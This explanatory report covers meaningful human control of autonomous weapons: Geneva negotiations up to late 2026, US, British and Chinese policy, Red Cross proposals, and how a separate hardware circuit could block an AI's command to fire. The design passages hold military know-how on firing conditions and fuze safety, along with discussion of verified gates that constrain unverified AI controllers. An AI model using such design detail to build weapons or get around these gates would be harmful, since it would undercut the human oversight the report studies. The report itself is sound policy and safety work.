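# Meaningful human control of autonomous weapons, and whether a hardware veto can supply it

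## Autonomous weapons, human control and the idea of a hardware veto

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening. Navies and armies have fielded such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. For more than ten years, governments have discussed limits on them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. Much of the discussion concerns meaningful human control, the demand that people keep enough knowledge, time and power over an attack for the decision to be theirs. States, lawyers and campaigners disagree about exactly what that demand includes. One engineering response is a hardware veto, a circuit separate from the weapon's AI that physically blocks firing unless fixed conditions are met.

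The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon broadly, as any weapon that, after activation, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The weapon does not have to use AI. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this definition the standard view because the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many states share it, and they point out that it covers missile interceptors and even landmines. For some years the British Ministry of Defence preferred a much narrower definition, which required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, the ministry could say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons.

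The CCW's expert group settled on wording close to the American wording. It finished negotiating a non-binding set of basic elements on 4 September 2026 (Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026). Its definition covers only lethal systems, meaning those that can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood object that this limit excludes little, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. The American wording may change, because the White House has told the Pentagon to review and update the directive that contains it, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

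### From detection to impact

A loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile, circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Israel developed an early one, the Harpy, in the 1990s to destroy mobile radars, which are hard to hit by ordinary means because their crews switch them on only briefly. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute described the Harpy to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023).

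The attack begins with detection, when the munition's receiver picks up a radar signal. Other kinds of attack use video for detection, and there is usually too much of it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recounts that the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts could not watch all the footage that drones sent back. Maven's machine-learning software goes through the footage and marks objects of interest.

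The next step is identification, which means determining what the detected object is. For a Harpy, the radar signal is more or less enough. Identification is harder for a camera-guided weapon, because its software must distinguish a tank from a tractor, perhaps through smoke or under a camouflage net.

Selection is the choice of which identified object to attack. A person using an ordinary guided missile picks a particular tank in a particular place. Boulanin explained that the user of an autonomous weapon instead programs in a category of target, and the weapon engages whatever it recognises as belonging to that category. The user may not know in advance which object that will be.

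Authorisation is a positive act by an identified person permitting an attack. Software cannot perform that act, but a designer can move it earlier or leave it out. Whoever launches a Harpy in its original form authorises an attack on whichever radar it finds, and nobody approves the particular radar. Other designs require authorisation later. Yasmin Afina of Chatham House, a London research institute, told the same committee about a company whose targeting software shows a pop-up and freezes all decision-making until an operator says whether the target is lawful.

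Then the weapon fires or, in the Harpy's case, dives. For that to happen, a current must reach a motor, a release mechanism or a detonator. On most modern weapons, software sends the command. A hardware veto acts on this step.

The last step is assessment, in which someone checks whether the radar is destroyed and whether the strike hurt anyone else, then decides whether to attack again. Software can compare images from before and after the strike, and if its result feeds straight into the selection of a new target, a second attack can follow the first without a person having looked at either. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, hold that under human control a weapon may not go from one attack to another unless a person orders it to.

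Diplomats and lawyers often call selecting and engaging targets the "critical functions" of a weapon. Few people object to software that flies the aircraft or steers the camera.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the operator's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects its target and delivers force "without any human input or interaction", according to a definition quoted in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026).

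If an operator is distracted, confused or cut off from the weapon, the attack does not happen when the operator is "in the loop" but goes ahead when the operator is "on the loop". This is why not objecting to an attack is different from authorising it, and why the American definition counts supervised weapons as autonomous even where the operator can override them.

One weapon can occupy all three positions. The Phalanx, a ship's gun for defence against missiles and aircraft, can wait for human approval or run autonomously when an incoming attack would overwhelm the crew. Active protection systems on tanks, which shoot at munitions about to hit the vehicle, offer the same choice. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises the Pentagon's categories because many existing weapons fit several of them, depending on their operating mode.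 It gives the example of the C-RAM, which defends against rockets, artillery and mortar shells.

Newer designs are not always more autonomous. Boulanin told the Lords that loitering munitions of the 1990s were "fire and forget", whereas operators can steer later versions and abort the mission. That control depends on a radio link, so the operator loses it for as long as an enemy jams the link. ARI regards operation without communications as both the strongest military case for autonomy and the situation with the highest risk of unintended attacks. A statement that a weapon "has a human in the loop" therefore describes one mode of use, and a reader also needs to know what the weapon does in its other modes.

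### AI that recommends targets

The phrase "defence AI" also covers decision-support systems, which do not carry out attacks themselves. The best-known example is Maven, which shows people possible targets and leaves them to decide what to do. According to press reports that ARI collects, US forces used Maven with Anthropic's Claude model inside it during the war against Iran in early 2026, and struck targets faster than human analysts alone could have sustained. Such systems are not autonomous weapons, because no strike follows until a person acts on their recommendations.

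Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons still raise overlapping concerns. If a system proposes targets faster than officers can examine them and the officers approve nearly everything, the software has in practice done much of the selecting. ARI writes that the Iran operations produced documented targeting errors and that it remains unclear whether analysts could properly assess the recommendations. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* accordingly calls for human judgement and control over both kinds of system. The difference between them matters for a hardware veto, because a veto inside a drone cannot stop an officer from accepting a bad recommendation and passing it to the crew of an ordinary bomber.

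### The three rules of attack

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, contains three rules that anyone planning an attack must apply. The radar hunt can illustrate each one.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. An enemy air-defence radar is a lawful target, but the weather radar at a civilian airport is not. The rule also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and an autonomous weapon may well fail to recognise them.

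Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Suppose the radar's crew has parked it beside a full apartment block. Even if the weapon identifies the radar perfectly, somebody still has to weigh the expected harm to the residents against the value of destroying one radar. The British organisation Article 36, which works on legal controls over weapons, argued in *Killer Robots* (2013) that no one can explain at what point the harm becomes excessive. Deciding this takes a moral judgement, and legal scholars and states disagree even about what counts as harm and what counts as advantage.

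Precautions are the steps that planners must take to spare civilians. In an example of Boulanin's, a commander might let the munition loiter for ten minutes instead of three hours, so that less can change on the ground between launch and impact. Fences and warnings can keep people out of the area around a military base. Sometimes the right precaution is to use a different weapon. Roff and Moyes read Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the treaty rule on precautions, as requiring human judgement for each attack, since it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

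All three duties fall on people. Boulanin warned the committee against speaking of weapons that comply with the law, because the law binds states and the people who act for them. He described a fairly common view among legal advisers that those people must ultimately make the evaluations that distinction and proportionality require. A machine can still enforce a limit that a person has set, such as the ten minutes of loitering, but a timer cannot take the apartment block into account.

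### What a hardware veto is

A hardware veto extends the idea of the timer. The AI that finds and tracks targets runs on one set of electronics, and the veto is a separate circuit between that AI and the mechanism that releases or detonates the weapon. The AI's command to fire has no effect unless the circuit's conditions are met, such as that the weapon is inside a permitted area, the permitted time has not run out and an officer's authorisation code has arrived. The circuit does not select targets and can only keep the weapon from firing.

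Engineers trust such a circuit because it is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same inputs. It can also be small enough to check completely. A circuit with ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 possible input combinations, and a test bench can run through all of them. Nobody can do the same for a model that takes in camera images, because there are far too many possible images. The model's rules also come from training data instead of a programmer's specification, so its makers have to estimate its behaviour by testing. ARI notes that such models can fail without warning when conditions differ from those in the training data. Safety certification developed around deterministic systems and does not accommodate these failures, according to *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defence research.

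Other fields use similar arrangements. In the Simplex architecture, a complex, unverified controller may act only while a simpler, verified system stands ready to take over. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, describes its spread to flight control and spacecraft. The attraction for a fast-moving technology is that engineers can make the safety argument about the gate alone and then replace the AI behind it as often as they like. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that researchers had never stated precisely when the safety argument survives such a replacement, and that it does not survive under one widely used way of certifying these gates.

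Weapons designers also have a precedent in permissive action links, the locks that states fit to nuclear weapons to prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses these locks alongside proposals for weapons with built-in limits on their use. More recently, Blycha, Myint and colleagues, who have a related patent filing, proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) putting a mission's rules on dedicated hardware inside the system, so that a refusal acts as a physical stop even when communications are down. The system could also require an "allow" from each designated officer before force is used.

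A predictable rule can still be wrong, and a hardware veto that checks the wrong condition will allow the wrong attack every time. The Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems run on traceable if-then code, and ARI acknowledges that older systems of this type have caused tragic accidents. Engineers could at least work out afterwards what had happened.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

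Article 36 put the phrase "meaningful human control" into circulation. The group's statement *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) records that it published *Killer Robots* on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. British ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less firm. According to the note, letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and could be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

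Article 36 answered that a promise of "human control" means little unless it specifies what the human does. It observed that a person always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and said that this alone is not sufficient. It asked for control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects of the attack. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the consequences.

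The phrase spread faster than this content did. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, observes that people began to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over an attack, a weapon or the weapon's critical functions. Boulanin told the Lords that some governments dislike the word "control" because it could suggest that an operator must steer the weapon at every moment. Roff and Article 36's then managing partner, Moyes, later reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer signals it, without understanding the situation, is not exercising control in any real sense.

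A circuit could keep a weapon inert until an identified officer enters a code, even if jamming stops the code from arriving. But it could not establish whether the officer knew about, for example, an apartment block near the target. Roff and Moyes wrote that even predictable, reliable and transparent technology cannot by itself ensure the necessary control. This leaves the question of which parts of human control a device can enforce and which need a person.

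## Establishing what the rules require of a human being

No treaty in force requires meaningful human control by name, so anyone assessing a weapon must use several texts with differing legal force. International humanitarian law binds every state, but some, including the United States and Turkey, have not joined the first Additional Protocol, which contains the treaty rule on precautions. The CCW expert group adopted a set of elements by consensus in September 2026, but they create no obligations. A government's national policy binds its own armed forces, but the government can change it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed stricter rules that are not yet binding on anyone.

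The elements are a good starting point because Russia, the United States and the governments that want a treaty all accepted them. The expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. For most of that time it worked on a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. He described the process a week after the adoption, in a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The UN makes such transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, but they give a fair idea of what each delegation thought it was accepting.

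### Which weapons the elements cover

Paragraph 25 of the group's report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. The legal scholar Aurel Sari analyses this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

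The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) changed the formula several times. In November 2024 it provisionally agreed on wording that covered systems able to "identify and/or select" targets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). That would have included a weapon that did only one of the two before engaging. The draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered only systems that identify, select and engage targets. Its main sentence did not yet mention loss of life.

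A few hours before the adoption, In den Bosch read his understanding of the paragraph into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them. A system's purpose or primary function makes no difference, and the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on them. On the chair's reading, the definition covers a ship's gun meant for shooting down missiles if the gun can kill people without an operator's intervention. If purpose counted, a government could argue that the definition excludes the gun. The definition would also seem to cover a weapon that waits for approval in one mode and fires by itself in another, because the weapon remains capable of firing by itself.

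In den Bosch also explained when a human choice of target takes a weapon out of the definition. If officers find a particular column of tanks and send munitions against it, they have chosen a "specific group of targets", which he defined as a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined. By implication, a weapon confined to such a group is not autonomous in the sense of paragraph 25. But if officers program in a category of target, such as a type of radar, and the munition selects which radar to attack, as the Harpy does, the weapon stays within the definition even though an officer ordered the launch.

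Sari finds the phrase "operating together" too loose. Earlier drafts referred to functionally integrated components, which left out equipment that a weapon can do without, such as a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase means much the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, one node may find the target, another validate it and a third fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Nobody can then say in advance which equipment makes up the weapon. States might even have to review the legality of sensors and software that are not weapons in themselves, under the first Additional Protocol's rule on new weapons. More immediately, it is hard for an assessor to judge whether people control a system without knowing where the system ends.

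### The measures on control and judgement

The elements require control and human judgement so that the use of an autonomous weapon complies with the law that applies in armed conflict. Paragraph 36 contains the practical measures, which come from the rolling text. The December 2025 draft had five.

Two accounts help trace what happened to the five. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, summarised the list as it stood at the start of the final week. After the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) reported what the group had removed. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) compared the draft of July 2026 with earlier versions.

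| Measure in the draft of December 2025 | Known changes and disputes up to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and with due regard for ethical considerations | The group removed the reference to ethical considerations, as Human Rights Watch reported |
| Ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements | A proposal by the chair in the last week left out the number of engagements, and several delegations asked him to restore it |
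| Ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning | The chair adopted the word "material" for the size of change that matters, because he found terms such as "substantially" ambiguous |
| Ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself | Human Rights Watch still found a measure on deactivation in the draft of early September |
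| Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects | The July draft no longer had the restriction on targets, and the ICRC asked for a stricter version of it |

The December draft said that states "should" take these measures "inter alia", so the list was neither mandatory nor complete. Delegations argued about its status until the end (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The ICRC insisted that every measure is necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options.

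None of the measures sets a numerical limit, and the ICRC itself told the group that they specify no maximum area or time for an autonomous weapon's operation. It also observed that some of them require only that a user be able to do something, such as deactivate the weapon, not that the user do it. A munition that loiters for ten minutes over an empty desert and one that loiters for three hours beside a town can therefore both have a time limit and a perimeter. The assessor has to ask who chose the limits, what that person knew about the area, and whether the limits made the weapon's effects foreseeable.

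The December draft also prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC found the same prohibition in paragraph 32 of the July draft and tied it to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. Under such a rule, an attack whose effects nobody could foresee would be prohibited even if an officer approved it.

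The July draft went further and required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In den Bosch acknowledged in the last week that some delegations did not accept these as agreed terms of humanitarian law. He tried to keep them by explaining what each one meant in this context, according to the United Nations transcript of the Thursday session. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version mentions none of the four. In den Bosch's later summary of the adopted text mentions a more modest requirement, that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Engineers recommend hardware vetoes largely because they are predictable and traceable, qualities that the elements no longer require by name.

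The paragraph number of the measures kept changing, which can confuse anyone who reads the debate itself. They were in paragraph 36 in July, paragraph 38 of a paper the chair circulated during the last week, paragraph 37 of Thursday's draft, and paragraph 36 again by Friday evening.

### Whether the control has to be human

The phrase that introduces the measures, which in December 2025 was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", also changed. In the last week the chair proposed "control and human judgement", and he used those terms when he presented the adopted text.

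Israel's delegate had objected that the older phrase, read as a single concept, could suggest ongoing human control over a weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people may exercise their judgement when they design the system, set its operating limits, plan the mission and decide to activate the weapon. Britain's delegate supported the change for a related reason, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep an attack lawful, but that the judgement applying the law must remain human.

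Portugal had said that control must be inherently human, and Human Rights Watch had asked the group to apply the word "human" to both "judgement" and "control". Greece also preferred the older wording but accepted the new one, because the draft made clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control. The wording matters in practice because, if "human" qualifies only "judgement", an electronically enforced boundary can count as a control, provided that a person used judgement in setting it. If control itself must be human, the electronics are at most a tool that a person uses to exercise it.

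A second dispute was over how long human control must last. Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to demand constant human control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy. He gave the example of air defence, where incoming threats arrive within seconds and a person could not usefully intervene.

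The ICRC took a position between the two. It agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but it holds that existing law does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. In the radar hunt, the munition could steer itself, but someone would have to know the search area well enough to foresee the effects of a strike anywhere in it. That is difficult for a large area or a long flight, but easy for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea.

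Canada similarly described judgement as the human role in deciding which actions will keep the anticipated effects lawful. Those actions may be direct or indirect and may come before or during the attack. Bangladesh warned that the word "indirectly" should not let human involvement become merely remote or procedural.

### What governments said they had accepted

Turkey joined the consensus with the most detailed reservations on record. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey takes "must" in the text to restate obligations that states already have. It also reads the measure on mission parameters as permitting autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters a human has authorised beforehand.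 It opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument.

Russia welcomed the report at the preparatory meeting but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. Its delegate called human control an important element in complying with humanitarian law, but said each state should decide the specific forms and methods of that control. Under that approach, an outside assessor would have very little basis for finding a state's control inadequate.

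Austria said that the outcome fell well below its expectations. It complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. One of these was the former paragraph 34. Under the corresponding provision in the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully. In den Bosch explained on the Thursday that the paragraph was deleted because some delegations rejected the word "shall", which belongs in treaties, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already have. Brazil also regretted the deletion, and Armenia would have liked the text to address transfers.

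Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States were among the states insisting on weaker versions of widely supported provisions. It says the final version also dropped references to design and development, and narrowed its scope from all international law to humanitarian law. The chair's summary gives a slightly broader scope, "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase close to one Britain had suggested. Under either wording, the elements are mainly about how states use these weapons, and a manufacturer will find fewer design requirements in them than in the drafts.

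France reminded the others that the text was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one. The statements by Turkey and Russia do not alter the adopted words, but they show that an assessor cannot cite "control and human judgement" as if every government understood it to mean a person approving each attack.

### The November 2026 conference

The group sent the CCW's Seventh Review Conference a report recommending that it endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue. Supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led them and wanted to finish negotiations within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

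On 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, but no treaty mandate. States will decide only at the end of the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing humanitarian law already governs the technology. Because the CCW works by consensus, any party can block a binding protocol in 2028.

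The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Opponents of a treaty are in a minority, although the counts vary. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. In November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Votes at the UN General Assembly show wider margins. Its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and in October 2026 an Assembly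 committee recorded 163 votes in favour on the same subject, but such resolutions are recommendations. The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, but Russia has called other forums counterproductive, and a treaty does not bind states that do not join it.

### American policy

A country's policy for its own armed forces is often more specific than anything agreed in Geneva. The main American text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Sari (2026), in a separate paper on target selection, cites the version of 25 January 2023. The White House has ordered a review of the directive, so an assessor should check whether a newer version has replaced the 2023 version.

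Under the 2023 version of the directive, designers must enable commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American government told the CCW's expert group in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every situation. A person may exercise judgement by approving an individual shot or by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then chooses its own targets. Sari points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment reserved to the operator. But the definition does not require an operator to make an assessment for every target.

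The directive's main safeguard is a review of the type of weapon. Before formal development starts, three senior officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the reviewers check whether the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intends. If it cannot, it should end the attack or get further input from the operator. The directive also requires realistic testing.

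Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select only objects as targets
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit on targets
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as electronic jamming

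The exemptions cover the ship's guns and tank protection systems that have been in service for years. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the separate legal review. The waiver could matter most in a war, when commanders want a new weapon quickly and its makers have had little time to test it.

The 2023 directive does not require a human in the loop for every strike. A fully autonomous weapon can pass the review, and the operator may have no further role after activating it. Public statements that American policy always keeps a human in the loop are therefore wrong about conventional weapons.

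The rule for nuclear weapons is stricter. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions in carrying out such a decision. These texts show that American officials and legislators can write an explicit requirement for human action when they want one.

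### British and Chinese policy

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper on military AI, Britain's Ministry of Defence calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry says this involvement may be real-time supervision, or control through limits that people set on a system's operation. Britain therefore rejects weapons without such involvement but, like the United States, does not require human approval of each strike.

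The British delegate in Geneva explained some of the reasoning by referring to the rule on precautions, under which people must judge the expected effects of an attack and the military advantage they anticipate from it. Armed forces then act on those judgements through measures that apply to the weapon, its use and the surroundings in which they use it. She warned that focusing on one person's responsibility at a single point in the weapon's life could overlook earlier controls. This approach gives weight to design and testing, but it also makes it harder to identify when someone considered the people near a particular target.

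China has supported a ban on a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it operates without human intervention throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, its effects are indiscriminate, and it can evolve, by learning, beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, a working off switch is enough to exclude it. The paper describes acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that remain under human control and that people can suspend at any time. In September 2026 China welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate for the next stage.

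A remote stop switch would matter a great deal under China's criteria, but under the British criteria it would be one control among several. The assessor would still have to find the human judgement behind the attack.

### What the Red Cross asks beyond this

The ICRC considered the July 2026 draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations but not sufficient as rules. Its August 2026 working paper proposed two additions so that the text would do more than restate humanitarian law.

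The first would prohibit states from developing or using an autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The wording resembles the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The prohibition would cover a drone that searches for human figures but not a munition that searches for tanks, because the munition's target profile represents a vehicle, even though it may kill the crew.

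The reasons are largely practical. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of unlawfully hitting civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. The paper adds that police forces could take up such weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups or criminals could acquire them. The ICRC also has ethical objections to letting machines make life-and-death decisions. It returned to the subject after the November conference in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law blog that calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

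The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars, which are military regardless of how they are being used. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service. An autonomous weapon that still has the bus in its target category could attack it after the soldiers have gone. Earlier versions of the rolling text contained such a restriction, and the ICRC asked for it again during the last week of negotiations.

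In the radar hunt, the second rule would allow a munition to search for air-defence radars, but not for a civilian airport's radar that an air force had borrowed, even while the borrowing made that radar a lawful target for other weapons. The rule would mean fewer judgements depended on recent information. It would not settle proportionality, because the air-defence radar beside the apartment block is a military objective by nature, and the munition could still search for it.

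## Designing a hardware veto and proving what it does

A simple circuit can check several of the limits that delegations discussed in Geneva, such as a perimeter, a time limit and a maximum number of attacks. An engineer builds a hardware veto by writing those limits and the officer's authorisation as one logical condition, then designing a circuit that lets the firing current through only while the condition holds.

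### The condition for firing

A basic version has five parts. The weapon fires only if:

- the AI requests it (R), and
- a valid, unexpired authorisation from a named person is present (A), and
- the weapon is inside the permitted area (P), and
- the time is within the permitted window (T), and
- the number of engagements so far is below the limit (N).

In symbols, F = R ∧ A ∧ P ∧ T ∧ N, where ∧ means "and", and each letter is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if false. The five letters on the right have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of values, and the weapon can fire in only one of them.

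| R | A | P | T | N | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fires | All five conditions hold |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Blocked | The AI has not found a target |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Blocked | The officer's authorisation has expired |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Blocked | Wind has carried the munition over the boundary |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Blocked | The time window has closed |
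| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Blocked | The weapon has already made its one permitted attack |
| 1 | 1 | unknown | 1 | 1 | Blocked | The navigation receiver gives no usable position |

An officer's code cannot fire the weapon by itself, because R would still be 0. The last row shows that the circuit must treat a missing reading as a 0. If it ignored missing readings, a broken receiver would in effect remove the perimeter.

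Each letter stands for a smaller test. For A, the circuit checks a digital signature against a list of officers, then checks the expiry time and whether the officer signed for this weapon and this mission. For N, it compares a stored count with the limit, and the count has to survive a power cut.

The area and time conditions need care because an attack takes time. A drone can be inside the perimeter when it releases a bomb that lands outside. If a munition needs 20 seconds to dive and the window closes at noon, the circuit must block any dive that begins after 11:59:40. To handle such delays, the gate in David Reichwein's *Closing the Authorization Gap* (2026) checks every state that the machine could reach before its actuators respond. Reichwein's company, AI², promotes hardware gates for AI systems, including weapons.

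None of the five conditions describes the target, so all five can be 1 even when the radar-hunting munition finds a radar beside an apartment block.

### Building the circuit

The engineer must next decide where to interrupt the firing energy and how to keep a fault from closing the gap. Fuze designers have worked on this problem for a century. A fuze detonates a munition, but it must also keep the munition from exploding in storage, in transport and near its own launcher. Redington (2024), a US Army engineer, recounts in the presentation *Proving Fuze Safety* that fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and that warheads tended to go off unintentionally. During the Second World War, designers began to require two independent "environments", physical conditions that launch produces and storage does not, before a fuze could arm. For an artillery shell, the two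 can be the shock of firing and the spin.

The American fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, dates in its current version from 2017. Five years earlier, the chairman of the Army's fuze safety board presented its planned requirements: Janow (2012), in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*. Several of them would suit a hardware veto:

1. Put more than one switch in the path of the energy. For many electronic fuzes, the plan called for at least three, with at least one static and one dynamic. A static switch can simply stay closed, but a dynamic one passes energy only while a changing signal drives it, so a component that sticks in one position cannot arm the fuze.
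2. Use separate logic for safety. The logic that controls arming should do nothing else, and the designer should isolate it from the munition's other processes.
3. Make at least two safety features independent, so that one cause is unlikely to defeat both.
4. Let the fuze arm only after it has sensed the conditions of a real launch.

A veto also needs its own sensors. The *Fuze Safety Design Quiz*, a training presentation, describes a munition whose guidance processor signals to the fuze that an accelerometer has measured ten times the force of gravity for eight seconds. The quiz rejects this as an arming environment, partly because the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly. A veto that gets position data from the AI's navigation software has the same weakness, because one software error could produce both the request to fire and the false reading that permits it.

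To estimate how safe a design is, fuze engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that could cause an accident, alone or in combination. If two independent failures with probabilities A and B must both occur, the probability of an accident is AB. If either is enough, it is A + B − AB. For launched munitions, Redington gives a maximum chance of unintended arming of one in a million before launch, one in 10,000 before the munition leaves the tube, and one in 1,000 before it reaches a safe distance.

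Redington also writes that engineers may assume software fails every time, instead of estimating its reliability, provided that other parts of the design keep the overall risk low enough. A veto's designer can likewise assume that the AI always requests fire at the worst possible moment. R is then always 1, and the safety argument depends entirely on the other four conditions.

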